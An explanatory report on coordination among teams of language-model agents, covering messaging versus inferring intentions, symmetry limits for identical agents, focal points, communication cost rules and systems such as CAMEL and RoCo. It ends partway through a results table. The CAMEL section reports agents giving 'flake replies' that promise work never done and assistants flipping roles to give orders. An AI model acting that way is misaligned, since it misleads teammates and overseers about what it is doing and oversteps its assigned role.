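# How Teams of Language-Model Agents Coordinate: Talking, Inferring Intentions, and How Each Fails

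## What it means for agents to share intentions

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task by taking actions such as searching a folder, editing a file or moving a robot. Developers often run several agents at once on a shared task. Like human colleagues, each agent needs some idea of what the others are about to do, and that idea may be missing or wrong. Agents can tell one another what they intend in ordinary language, or each can infer the others' plans from their actions and the situation.

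### The agent and its context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent teams, breaks this loop into steps. The agent receives an observation *x*, retrieves relevant memories, reasons, plans towards its goal and picks one action *u*. A tool carries out the action and returns a result *o*. The agent stores the triple (*x*, *u*, *o*) in memory and starts again. All three entries come from the agent's own work, so a teammate's plan enters the triple only if it arrives as an observation.

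The language model in the agent's loop retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything the agent needs to know at a given step must be in the text that the program passes to the model. This text is the context, which Anthropic, in *Context windows*, likens to a working memory. For a coding agent, it holds the instructions, tool descriptions, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and everything it has written so far. The context grows with each turn, up to a limit that Anthropic puts at one million tokens.

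Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes text. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters or three quarters of a word per token, and a count of 1,695 tokens for the US Declaration of Independence. Companies charge for their models by the token, at different rates for text the model reads, text it writes, and text it has read before and can reuse. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, which are working notes that come before the answer, and customers pay for those too.

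A message between agents uses tokens when the sender writes it and again when each recipient reads it. It then stays in the recipient's context for the rest of the job, and Anthropic warns that models recall information less accurately as their context fills. Thinking silently about a teammate also uses tokens.

### Two agents and one line of code

Suppose a Python program lists its users by name, using `sorted(names)` to order them. Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones, so Ana, bob and Cy come out as Ana, Cy, bob. One developer asks an agent, the case agent, to make the sort ignore case. Another developer asks a different agent, the order agent, to put the list in descending order.

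The case agent rewrites the line as `sorted(names, key=str.lower)`. The list becomes Ana, bob, Cy, and the agent's tests pass. Meanwhile, the order agent rewrites the same line as `sorted(names, reverse=True)`. Its list becomes bob, Cy, Ana, and its tests pass too. When somebody tries to combine the edits, Git, the program most developers use to merge separate changes, finds two different replacements for one line and stops with a conflict. Keeping either line would drop the other request. Both developers needed `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=True)`, which gives Cy, bob, Ana and is easy to write if one knows of both requests.

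The two requests come from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of paired coding tasks built around conflicts like this one.

Neither agent knew because their contexts are separate, even if both run on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for running its coding agent in groups, a new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and a starting prompt from the lead agent, but not the lead's earlier conversation. The agents may not see each other's edits either. When the agents in Mediratta and colleagues' experiments work in parallel, each starts from the same code and keeps its changes to itself until the end, so an order agent that opened the file late in the job would still find the old line there. Plans are harder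 to see than edits, because before the case agent changes any file, its decision to add a key exists only as a few sentences in its own context.

Partial observability means that each agent sees only part of the situation, including only part of its teammates' work. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's record of a house goes out of date whenever its partner moves something in another room. Talking does not remove the problem entirely, because messages go out of date too. Agents that all speak at once may be reasoning from contributions that their teammates have already abandoned. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents communicate, calls this risk state staleness.

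### Ways out of the conflict

The obvious remedy is for the agents to talk. Before editing the line, the case agent writes that it is about to make the sort ignore case and asks whether anyone else needs to change that line. The order agent replies that it needs descending order. They agree that the case agent will add both options and the order agent will leave the line alone. Each has now made a commitment, a stated promise about its future actions that a teammate can rely on.

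To share intentions, agents need a message channel, which is any way to send each other text while they work. In Anthropic's teams, every agent has a mailbox, and the software delivers new messages automatically. One of the channels that Mediratta and colleagues supply is just a shared file, which agents add lines to and must reopen to see new ones. An agent that reopens the file only after rewriting the sort learns of the conflict too late to avoid it, but perhaps in time to repair it. The case agent must also do what it promised.

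An agent can infer a teammate's intention without a communication channel, but it needs some evidence to infer from. If the order agent can see the case agent's new line, it can infer the aim from `key=str.lower` and add its own option beside it. If both agents start at the same moment in separate copies of the code, there is no edit to read. The order agent can then make only a fairly weak guess from the situation, for instance from the fact that the list mixes capitals and small letters in a way that someone is bound to complain about.

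Some designers prompt their agents to make such guesses deliberately and call this theory of mind, a term borrowed from psychology. *ToM2Vec* (2026) defines it as the ability to model another agent's unobserved mental state from its behaviour, a definition that goes back to Premack and Woodruff in 1978. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions among these mental states. In work on agent teams, the term usually means only a prompt or software module that makes an agent reason about what a teammate believes, wants or will do. This usage leaves open whether the model understands other minds in anything like the human way.

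*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, reduces the theory-of-mind prompt to four steps. The agent assesses the scene, corrects its belief about its teammate by comparing the teammate's predicted and actual actions, predicts the teammate's next action, and chooses the best response to that prediction. For example, an order agent might predict that its teammate will edit an unrelated function, but then see the sort line change instead. It might then conclude that the teammate is working on the sort, and add the new key to its own version rather than overwrite it.

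An orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the work and assigns it to the others, removes the need to guess. It receives both requests, finds that they affect the same line, and gives that line to one agent with both options in the brief. But getting both requests to the orchestrator is difficult, because the two developers may never have heard of each other. Mediratta and colleagues also argue that in a large organisation one planner would have to collect requests from thousands of people, making it a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

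Agents can also agree in advance on a rule for who edits what. The rule may assign roles, so that the case agent owns everything to do with the user list, or it may be a convention, such as letting the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet edit any disputed line. Yuan and colleagues object to fixed roles because, they argue, the right division of labour changes with the scene. In the sorting example, the rule also fails because it decides who writes the line but not what the line must do. The case agent, as owner, adds its key and stops, while the order agent stands aside, so nobody reverses the list. Such rules are enough when agents only have to keep out of each other's way, but here the agent writing the line has to know what both agents want. Taking turns avoids this problem because the later agent can build on the earlier one's finished line, though one agent has to wait.

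### Explicit dialogue and intention inference

The two surveys sort these methods into explicit and implicit communication, and they largely agree on what counts as explicit. Qi and colleagues define it as exchanging information through well-defined message formats, which can range from design documents to free conversation. Yan and colleagues define it as direct exchange with a clear, easily interpreted meaning, and they separate natural language from code or structured data.

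Definitions of implicit communication differ. Yan and colleagues define it from the sender's side, as an agent conveying information indirectly through its actions or cues in the environment. Qi and colleagues define it from the receiver's side, as an agent inferring the intentions and states of others from their behavior and from changes in the environment. If the case agent rewrites a line without considering any other agent, it is not conveying anything in the ordinary sense, but the order agent can still infer its aim from the line. Coordination depends on what the order agent concludes, so the receiver's side is the better place to start.

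This report mainly uses two narrower terms to compare teams that talk with teams that guess. Explicit dialogue is coordination through natural-language messages between agents. It excludes code and structured documents, which both surveys count as explicit. Intention inference is working out what a teammate plans to do from its actions, role or situation, without being told. It is narrower than implicit communication because it covers only plans, not everything an agent might pick up about its surroundings. It is also wider in one respect, because an agent can infer a plan from a role before anybody has acted. Theory-of-mind prompting is one way to produce such inferences, but often an agent only needs to read `key=str.lower` and draw the natural conclusion.

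"Without being told" carries most of the weight in that definition, and some common arrangements make it hard to apply.

Agents can use a shared file either to send messages or to infer each other's intentions. If the case agent writes "please keep my key when you edit this" in a notes file, or in a comment beside the line itself, it is sending a message. If the order agent just opens the program and finds the key there, it is inferring the case agent's intention. Shared task lists are closer to messages than they look, because an agent that marks "make sort ignore case" as in progress is announcing a plan, in a fixed form instead of a sentence.

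Mediratta and colleagues class commit histories, Git's records of past changes, as an implicit way to share intentions because a developer can guess a colleague's goals from them. They class issues and pull requests, the discussion threads attached to a project, as explicit. The implicit label fits the changes themselves, but each commit also includes a description written by its author, which an agent could easily use to address a teammate. The classification should depend on whether the writer states the plan or the reader has to infer it.

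Numbers are the hardest case to classify. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, they instructed the agents to communicate in each round by sending exactly ten numbers, which had no meaning assigned in advance. Qi and colleagues classify the study as implicit communication because the agents convey information through observable choices. That seems wrong, since the agents had a message channel and knew they were to use it, even though they lacked a common vocabulary and had no explicit dialogue. If instead two agents were working through a numbered list, and one saw the other take item 12 and moved on to 13, the number would be part of an action, and the agent would be inferring the other's plan from that action.

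Agents can share what they see without sharing what they intend to do. In the household simulation of Szlatincsán and colleagues, a robot and a simulated human who are in the same room can pool their knowledge of where objects are and what state they are in. They don't exchange plans, and the receiver cannot tell whether a fact came from its partner. The researchers reasonably decline to call this communication-free, but each agent still has to infer the other's intentions. A coding equivalent would be a tool that kept both agents' copies of the sort line constantly in sync without explaining why the line had changed.

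### What would count as evidence

If teams with a message channel sort correctly more often than teams without one, that alone is not enough to show that dialogue helps. Mediratta and colleagues divide any method of coordination into four parts: when each agent acts, what it can see of the other's work, how the agents can exchange information beyond the code, and how their separate changes are combined. A fair test changes one part and keeps the others, the model and the tasks the same. Even then, an agent with a message channel also knows that it has a colleague, so the researchers include agents that know of a peer but cannot write to it.

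Teams have to be measured by joint success, the share of tasks in which the combined work satisfies every agent's requirement. The two sorting agents each pass their own tests, so scoring them separately would rate the team as perfect. It also helps to compare the team with a single agent given the whole task. If that agent cannot write the line either, the problem is programming ability rather than coordination.

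Inference is harder to test because agents can reach a good outcome without it, either by luck or because the task had only one sensible division. Szlatincsán and colleagues also distinguish reacting to a partner from anticipating it. An order agent reacts if it sees the new key and works around it, and anticipates if it expected the key before it appeared. Researchers can tell these apart by having each agent write down a prediction of its partner's next action and comparing it with what the partner does, giving no credit for naming an action already under way. They also need to compare results with the predictions switched on and off, because an agent may predict correctly without acting any better for it.

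In dialogue, too, one agent may send a message that the other doesn't use. Someone has to compare the message log with the edits to check whether the order agent saw the note before it changed the line, and whether the final code follows what the two agents agreed.

Approaches also differ in how many tokens they use and in latency, the time that passes before the team acts or finishes. An approach with higher joint success may still be the worse choice where errors do little harm but the team must act quickly. A conclusion drawn from the sorting task may not hold for two robots that only have to choose different rooms to search.

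Several kinds of evidence show how agents coordinate, and because their weaknesses differ, agreement between them counts for more than a strong result in any one. Theory establishes what agents can achieve with and without messages, under assumptions that real agents may break. Demonstration systems show that a design can work, generally on tasks their builders picked. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but they use small teams and artificial tasks. Transcript analysis locates the moment when one agent misread another, but it relies on the judgement of whoever labels the transcripts. Cost measurements seem the most reliable, although token prices differ between companies and change over time. Reports from systems in use cover the largest teams and the most realistic work, but they are often written by the company that built the system and seldom include a comparison team that did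 the same job another way.

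## What theory says about coordinating with and without messages

Two agents that cannot talk may both start a job that needs only one of them, or go to different places when a job needs both at once. Yuan and colleagues model these problems with a table of eight coloured balls. At each step, both agents reach for a ball at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. They collect a light ball only if exactly one of them reaches for it, so they have to diverge, or choose different targets. They collect a heavy ball only if both reach for it, so they have to converge on the same target. Two agents that always choose different balls collect eight light balls in four steps, while one agent alone needs eight.

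The agents in a team are often copies of one model with nearly identical prompts. Yuan and colleagues argue that such copies fall into a symmetry trap, failing both to split up and to meet when they should. Part of their argument is arithmetic that holds for any model.

### Limits on identical agents

Suppose *N* agents each choose one of *K* targets, where *K* ≥ *N*. A language model usually samples its answer from a probability distribution, so each agent has some probability *p* of choosing each target. Agents with the same model, prompt and view of the table have the same probabilities, but each samples separately.

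In principle such agents can always converge. If the shared distribution puts all its weight on the red ball, everybody reaches for red. Diverging is harder. Two agents collide with a probability equal to the sum of *p*² over all the targets, and this sum is smallest, at 1/*K*, when every target is equally likely. Two agents with one shared distribution therefore choose different targets with probability at most 1 − 1/*K*. For *N* agents, Yuan and colleagues prove that the limit is

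(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

The terms come from treating the agents as if they draw one after another. The second agent avoids the first one's target with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. With eight targets, five agents all choose different targets at most about one time in five.

Two agents facing eight light balls succeed on the first step with probability at most 7/8. The limit falls to 5/6 with six balls left, 3/4 with four, and 1/2 with two. Multiplying the four limits gives 0.27, so the agents waste at least one step in almost three out of four attempts. On average they need about 5.7 steps, which is still fewer than one agent would need alone.

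These figures are too optimistic for real models because they assume that the agents spread their choices evenly. If both agents each choose the red ball 90% of the time, they collide more than 80% of the time. At temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness from the model's choices, identical agents collide every time.

In another respect 0.27 is too pessimistic. The calculation assumes that the agents still share one distribution after the first step, but by then one has taken red and the other blue, and both may know it. If each reasons that whoever took the ball nearer the top of the list should keep to the top half, and the other to the bottom half, they can finish in four steps whenever the first step succeeds, which happens with probability up to 7/8. Experiments are needed to show whether models notice this.

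Two agents either diverge or converge, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one. If they spread their choices evenly and diverge with probability 7/8, they converge with probability only 1/8. To do well on both kinds of ball, they have to recognise which kind they face and change how they choose.

### When the agents differ

Designers can try to break the symmetry by making the agents different, for example by giving them different models or instructions. Yuan and colleagues measure the difference between two agents by the total variation distance, *δ*, which is 0 if the agents choose every target with the same probabilities and 1 if there is no target that both might choose. The overlap, 1 − *δ*, is the sum over all targets of the smaller of the two agents' probabilities.

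Two agents both choose red with a probability equal to the product of their separate probabilities of choosing red. This product is never larger than the smaller of the two, so the chance of converging is at most 1 − *δ*. The chance of diverging is at most 1 − (1 − *δ*)²/*K*. For eight targets, this gives:

| Distance *δ* | Highest chance of different targets | Highest chance of the same target |
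|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entries are upper bounds, and a pair with *δ* = 0.5 may do much worse on both. In a larger team, the most similar pair limits divergence and the least similar pair limits convergence. A lasting difference between agents, such as giving one of them a contrarian personality, helps with light balls and hurts with heavy ones. When a table has both light and heavy balls, *δ* has to switch between 1 and 0 from ball to ball.

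### What a rule or a message changes

One bit of information is enough to tell two agents apart. One can be the Leader and the other the Follower, with each knowing both labels. The agents also need a rule for choosing balls. For instance, both take the first heavy ball on the list, but with light balls the Leader takes the first and the Follower takes the last. With this rule, they clear eight light balls in four steps every time and always choose the same heavy ball.

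The rule depends on both agents seeing the balls in the same order. If the Follower's list is reversed, its last ball is the Leader's first, so the agents collide on every light ball. Sorting the balls by name before applying the rule fixes this, provided both agents do it.

A message can replace the rule. If one agent writes "I'll take the first four, you take the last four" and the other complies, the chance of finishing in four steps rises from 0.27 to 1. But one agent has to write first, and two copies may send the same message at the same moment, though that probably does less harm than colliding over a ball. If each claims the first or second half of the list at random, they clash half the time, and the chance that they are still clashing after three rounds is 1/8. It would be better for each to send a random number between 1 and 100 and let the agent with the lower number go first.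 They would then tie in one round out of a hundred on average if the numbers were truly random, but numbers from a language model may well not be.

People also run into this problem. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had volunteers play a "battle of the sexes", a game in which two players gain by matching but each prefers a different match. Players coordinated best when only one of them could send messages, and there was more conflict when both could. Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) studies games of this type in which messages aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. It shows that such messages help, but cannot produce complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly. The agents at the table share one score, so their interests don't conflict. Coding agents that work for different developers might have conflicting interests, for instance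 over whose change has to wait.

### Focal points

Sometimes people converge without any message. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In another of his tests, which Colwell recounts on a blog, seven of eight people with the same map chose to meet at the bridge on it. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

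Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Players who choose at random win about once in a hundred games. People do better because they tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. The payoffs don't explain this, since matching on 50 is worth no more than matching on 37, so Aharon and colleagues add a salience function, which scores how strongly each matching outcome stands out. An outcome can score higher because it is extreme, central or the only one of its kind. Two players find the same focal point only if they score the options in roughly the same way.

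The usual measure of success is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly selected players made the same choice. It is the same quantity as the collision probability above, but here players want to collide. If 20 of 50 players say 1, ten say 50, ten say 100 and the other ten each say a different number, the index is 0.23, or 23 times what random choice would give.

Instructions also affect how often players agree. In the human experiments that Aharon and colleagues repeat with language models, some players simply pick an answer, some guess what a partner would pick, and some try to coordinate with a partner who is also trying. Asked to pick a city, someone from Leeds might say Leeds. They might guess that a stranger would say London, and would have even more reason to say London if the stranger were trying to match them. When players simply picked, language models agreed with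 each other more than people did, but their lead shrank under the other two instructions. The models' agreement when simply picking may show only that they have similar habits.

Lecture slides titled *Focal points* (2005) add that all players must perceive the same unambiguous signal, know that the others have perceived it, know that the others know this, and so on. Partial observability easily breaks this condition. The ball at the top of the list is a focal point only for agents that know their lists agree. With light balls, a focal point is harmful because it draws both agents to the same target.

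An agent may also see a focal point where there isn't one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. They win ten points together if he is right and lose ten if he is wrong. Alice can give up five points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or she can signal with a light without losing any points, but they have never agreed what the light means. If Bob always guesses, and reads the signal as she intends with probability *q*, signalling earns 20*q* − 10 points on average. Removing the wall earns five for certain, so the light is worth using only if *q* is above 3/4. Without a convention, *q* is about 1/2 and the light earns nothing on average. Yet in one game Google's Gemini 3 Pro decided that the light meant cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog and judged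 that reading natural.

### Why predicting a copy adds nothing

Theory-of-mind prompting, which has each agent predict the other's choice and respond to it, can fail when the agents are copies of each other. Suppose two copies each want a light ball. The first predicts that its copy will take the ball it would have chosen itself, say red, so it takes blue. The second reasons the same way and also takes blue. After the collision, both correct themselves in the same way, so they collide again.

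Randomness lets the two agents choose different balls, but not reliably. If they draw separately from the same distribution over the eight balls, the chance of diverging is at most 7/8. Predicting the other agent's choice and then avoiding it does not raise this limit. It gives each agent a new distribution, but the two distributions are still identical. Because the draws are separate, the prediction also contains no information about which ball the other agent will draw.

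With heavy balls, predictions can make things worse. If red and blue stand out equally, one agent may predict red while the other predicts blue. Each then goes where it expects its partner to be, and they miss each other. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions were right more than 90% of the time on heavy balls, where agents did well without predictions, and only about 30% of the time on light ones. Telling agents that they are copies of each other isn't enough either. Hayler and colleagues found that models generally coordinated worse after being told this.

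A prediction about a teammate is informative when the teammate differs from the predictor or has already done something visible, such as adding `key=str.lower` to the sort line.

### When a message is worth sending

Messages take time to write and read, so agents should not announce everything. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) gives a rule for deciding what to announce, developed for simulated helicopter pilots that ran on hand-written rules, not language models. In an earlier version, the commander once flew home alone and abandoned its company at the battle position. Another time, a scout crashed into a hillside and the other helicopters waited indefinitely for its report.

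Tambe's system, STEAM, rests on joint intentions, a theory in which team members commit to an activity together and may not drop it until all of them know that it is over. If the pilots simply announced the start and end of every activity, they would flood the radio. STEAM therefore compares the expected results of speaking and staying silent. Let *B* be the team's benefit from ending an activity in good order, *C*c the cost of a message, and *C*mt the cost of miscoordination if some members don't know that the activity has ended. Let *τ* be the probability that they don't already know. Speaking yields *B* − *C*c and silence yields *B* − *τC*mt on average, so a pilot should speak only if

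*τ* × *C*mt > *C*c.

For the two coding agents that need to change the same sort line, the rule might work as follows. A message takes one minute of work, counting both writing and reading, and a merge conflict takes 20 minutes. The agents work in separate copies of the code, so the case agent estimates a 0.8 chance that its teammate doesn't know its plan. Staying silent would then lose 16 minutes on average, so the agent should send the message. It should do so unless it is at least 95% sure that its teammate already knows. If the change only corrects a typo, and a clash over it would take half a minute, silence loses 0.4 minutes on average and is the better choice. Tambe's pilots don't announce each point they pass on their route in clear weather, because everybody can see it and little depends on it. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because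 a mistake would be so harmful.

An agent is often unsure whether its news affects the team. Tambe adds *δ* (unrelated to the distance above), the probability that the event threatens the shared plan, and a nuisance cost *C*n for a false alarm. The pilot then speaks only if *δ* × *τ* × *C*mt > *C*c + (1 − *δ*) × *C*n. Suppose the case agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its edit matters to the order agent. The left side falls to eight minutes. If a false alarm wastes four minutes, the right side is three, and the agent should speak. If a false alarm makes the order agent abandon 20 minutes of good work, the right side is 11, and the case agent should keep quiet. Tambe also allows a weaker message that warns of a possible threat without calling off the plan, which avoids the nuisance cost but brings a smaller benefit.

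He compared balanced teams, which followed the rule, with cautious teams that always spoke and reckless ones that spoke only when the stakes were high. In a test with four helicopters under six sets of conditions, the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced one. Both completed the mission, but the reckless team got stuck. In another setting, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but performed badly when some helicopters arrived late at the meeting point. So the balanced team sent more messages than it needed when everything went well, but the extra messages may be worthwhile because they help it cope with problems such as late arrivals.

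STEAM's probabilities are only "low", "medium" or "high", and programmers supply the costs. The hard part is estimating *τ*, which requires guessing what a teammate knows. Tambe's pilots assume that nearby teammates see whatever they see. Language-model agents with separate contexts can't safely assume that, so they must infer something about the other agent before deciding whether to talk.

At the table of light balls, two identical agents that spread their choices evenly and ignore their histories need about 5.7 steps on average, compared with four if they divide the balls at the start. By the rule, an opening message that settles the division is worth sending if it takes less than about 1.7 steps.

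### Certainty over an unreliable channel

Tambe's calculation assumes that a message arrives. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) examine what happens when it might not, using an old puzzle about two generals on separate hills who will win only if they attack together. Neither will attack unless sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

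General A sends "Let's attack at dawn". The message arrives, but A does not know that, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived and needs a reply to it, and so on. No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some plan works and no plan works with fewer messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no plan works with fewer messages.

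The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who follow a correct plan attack only when the attack is common knowledge. They also prove that, if messages may get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages. So the generals never attack.

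The second result also holds if every message arrives but may take any length of time, as when a team communicates through a shared file that each agent reopens at no set time. Even a small, bounded uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge. If a message takes either no time or one second, and the sender cannot tell which, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second to reach, so the agents never reach them all. If the agents share a clock and know the maximum delay, a message that carries its sending time becomes common knowledge once that delay has passed.

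The theorem rules out a guarantee of simultaneous action, but not a high chance of it, which is enough for most teams of agents. Suppose each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost. One robot sends "lift the red ball at step five" three times, then lifts at step five without waiting for confirmation. The other lifts if it receives any of the three messages, so they fail to lift together once in a thousand attempts on average.

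Coding agents rarely have to act at the same instant. In the sorting example, the order agent can leave the line alone once the case agent replies that it has received the request. If the reply gets lost, the order agent may edit the line after all, causing a merge conflict that somebody can repair.

### What the models leave out

All these arguments assume that a message that arrives is understood, but agents that write in ordinary language can easily misunderstand each other. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, points out that adding a round of talk to a coordination game does not guarantee coordinated play, because if nobody expects the words to mean anything, nobody has a reason to act on them. Farrell proposed that listeners should believe a stated plan if the speaker would want to carry it out once they believed it. Robert Aumann replied that the speaker must also want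 to be believed only when telling the truth. Lo makes common knowledge of the language part of the game.

Suppose the case agent writes "I'll handle the sort line", meaning that it will make the sort ignore capitals. The order agent thinks this also covers the descending order it was asked to add, so it leaves the line alone. The edits merge without a conflict, but nobody has reversed the list. The message has replaced a visible merge conflict with an error that only a later test or a user will reveal.

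A message may also go unread, or sit in an agent's context without affecting what the agent does. Tambe's decision tree has no branch for this, but one is easy to add. If *r* is the probability that the recipient understands the message and acts on it, a message is worth sending only if *r* × *τ* × *C*mt > *C*c. In the sorting example, the expected benefit falls from 16 minutes to eight if the order agent acts on only half the messages it receives, but the message is still easily worth a minute. The right side should also include a term for the damage that misread messages do, which could well be larger than *C*c.

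Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge is also too generous for language models. In the version they mostly use, an agent knows everything that follows from the information it has, whether or not it has worked out the consequences. By that standard, an order agent with the case agent's warning in its context knows about the planned edit, even if it then rewrites the line without taking the warning into account.

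## Systems that coordinate by talking

In 2023, several research groups began building teams of language-model agents that coordinate in plain English. In theory, a message can break the tie between two identical agents, as long as the recipient understands it and acts on it. Most of the early teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The designs are still relevant, and so are the weaknesses of the tests, because using a stronger model does not add a comparison that a test left out.

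### Giving and taking instructions

A person who uses a chatbot for a long job has to keep telling it what to do next. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gives the prompting to a second agent. The person supplies only a rough idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. An agent called the task specifier then turns the idea into a concrete task, in this case building a bot that watches social media for good and bad comments about a stock and trades on them.

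The stock trader becomes the "AI user", which gives instructions, and the programmer becomes the "AI assistant", which carries them out. The trader first asks the programmer to install the libraries it needs, and the programmer replies with a list and the installation commands. The trader then asks for the code that loads the libraries, and so on. At each turn, the AI user reads the conversation so far, *M*, and writes an instruction *I*. The AI assistant reads *M* and *I* and writes a solution *S*, and the program adds the pair (*I*, *S*) to *M*.

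Humans write text only at the start of this loop, in what Li and colleagues call inception prompts. The two agents' prompts are nearly symmetrical. Each states the task and both agents' roles, and warns the agent never to swap roles. The user agent must give one instruction at a time, in a fixed format, and may not ask questions. The assistant must offer a specific solution, refuse honestly if it cannot do something, start each reply with "Solution" and end it by requesting the next instruction.

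The conversation ends when the user agent writes a code word that means the task is done. Before Li and colleagues added the code word, the agents could keep thanking each other and saying goodbye indefinitely. The program also stops the conversation if the user agent gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant starts giving instructions, if either agent reaches the model's token limit, or after 40 messages. The 40-message limit keeps down the cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length.

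Even with these prompts, Li and colleagues saw four breakdowns. Sometimes the assistant just repeated the instruction. Sometimes it gave what they call a flake reply, such as "I will do something", and then did nothing. A partner that relies on such a commitment will wait for work that isn't coming. Some pairs fell into endless loops of pleasantries, and a few recognised the loop but couldn't get out of it. In the fourth breakdown, role flipping, the assistant started giving orders and the user agent obeyed.

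The symmetry problem helps explain role flipping. Both CAMEL agents run on the same model and read the same conversation, so little besides their prompts distinguishes them. As the conversation grows, the prompt becomes a smaller part of what each agent reads.

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, later examined CAMEL conversations for role flipping. CAMEL's "Instruction" and "Solution" labels helped, because they show when an agent is writing in its partner's role. Flipping was among the most common errors they found. It happened most often when an agent seemed confused about how to respond, and it was more likely in long conversations with frequent interruptions. A fading prompt could explain this, but so could a hard task, which may both confuse an agent and prolong the conversation. Searching for labels also misses an agent that keeps its own label while in effect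 taking charge.

Li and colleagues tested whether the conversations produced good work on 100 general tasks and 100 coding tasks, using agents that ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 condensed each conversation into one final solution, which judges compared with an answer that GPT-3.5 had written in a single attempt. In 453 human votes on the general tasks, CAMEL's solution won 76.3% of the time and the single answer won 10.4%; the rest were draws. GPT-4, also acting as a judge, preferred CAMEL's solution on 73% of the general tasks and 76% of the coding tasks.

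This does not show that two agents do better than one, because CAMEL had many turns to work in and a stronger model to write up the result, while the single agent had neither. Summarising the conversations was sensible, because the judges could otherwise have recognised them by their format, but GPT-4 should then have rewritten the single answers too. A closer test would let one GPT-3.5 agent work for the same number of turns, prompting itself to continue, and then have GPT-4 tidy up its work in the same way. The votes also recorded which solution looked better, not which was correct.

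According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, pairs like this one benefit from oversight because one agent can correct the other's mistakes. CAMEL's basic prompts tell the user agent not to declare the task finished until the assistant has solved it, but they don't tell it to look for errors along the way. Li and colleagues also describe an optional critic, either an agent or a person, that chooses between proposals.

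The CAMEL agents also had almost no private information. Both knew the task and had read every message, and the user agent acted much like an orchestrator with a single worker. Talking helps more when each agent knows something the others don't.

### Agreeing on each move

Robot arms on different sides of a table may be able to see and reach different things. In *RoCo* (2023), Mandi, Jain and Song gave each arm its own GPT-4 agent to speak for it. Each agent's prompt has up to six parts:

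- the goal of the task
- the conversation and actions from earlier rounds
- what this arm can do and reach
- how to reply to the others
- what this arm can see now, along with the messages so far in this round
- why the last plan failed, if it did

The agents talk before every move. Each agent ends its message by either passing the discussion on or proposing a final plan that gives every arm something to do. It may propose a plan only if every agent has spoken at least once in that round. Without this rule, the first speaker could assign work to an arm before hearing what that arm can reach.

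A program then checks in five steps whether the plan will work. The first four test whether the program can read the plan, whether the actions respect the task's rules and each arm's abilities, whether the arms' joints can reach the target positions, and whether the arms would collide. If the task requires the agents to plan a path through space, the program also checks that the points along it are reachable, free of collisions and evenly spaced. If the plan fails, the program adds the reason to every agent's prompt and the agents discuss the plan again. After a set number of failures, the round ends without any movement.

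RoCo's agents discuss the plan among themselves, but much of the coordination happens in ordinary software that they share. Once a plan passes, a single motion planner moves all the arms, so an agent can't agree to one thing and then do another, as a coding agent can. The program that checks for collisions also covers the whole table.

In one of the six tasks, Sort Cubes, three arms stand along a row of seven panels. Alice can reach panels 1 to 3, Bob 3 to 5, and Chad 5 to 7. Each has to put its own cube on a particular panel and knows only its own goal. Suppose Alice's blue square belongs on panel 2 but starts on panel 5. Bob has to carry it to panel 3 before Alice can pick it up. He would have no reason to do this unless Alice asked, since his own goal doesn't involve the blue square.

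Mandi and colleagues compared the talking arms with a single GPT-4 planner that saw everything, knew what every arm could do, received the same feedback and chose all the moves. This comparison shows what a team gains or loses by dividing the planning. They also tested the agents with either the history of earlier rounds or the reasons for failed plans removed from their prompts. The table gives the share of successful runs out of 20 per task.

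| Task | Planner that sees everything | Dialogue | Dialogue without history | Dialogue without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
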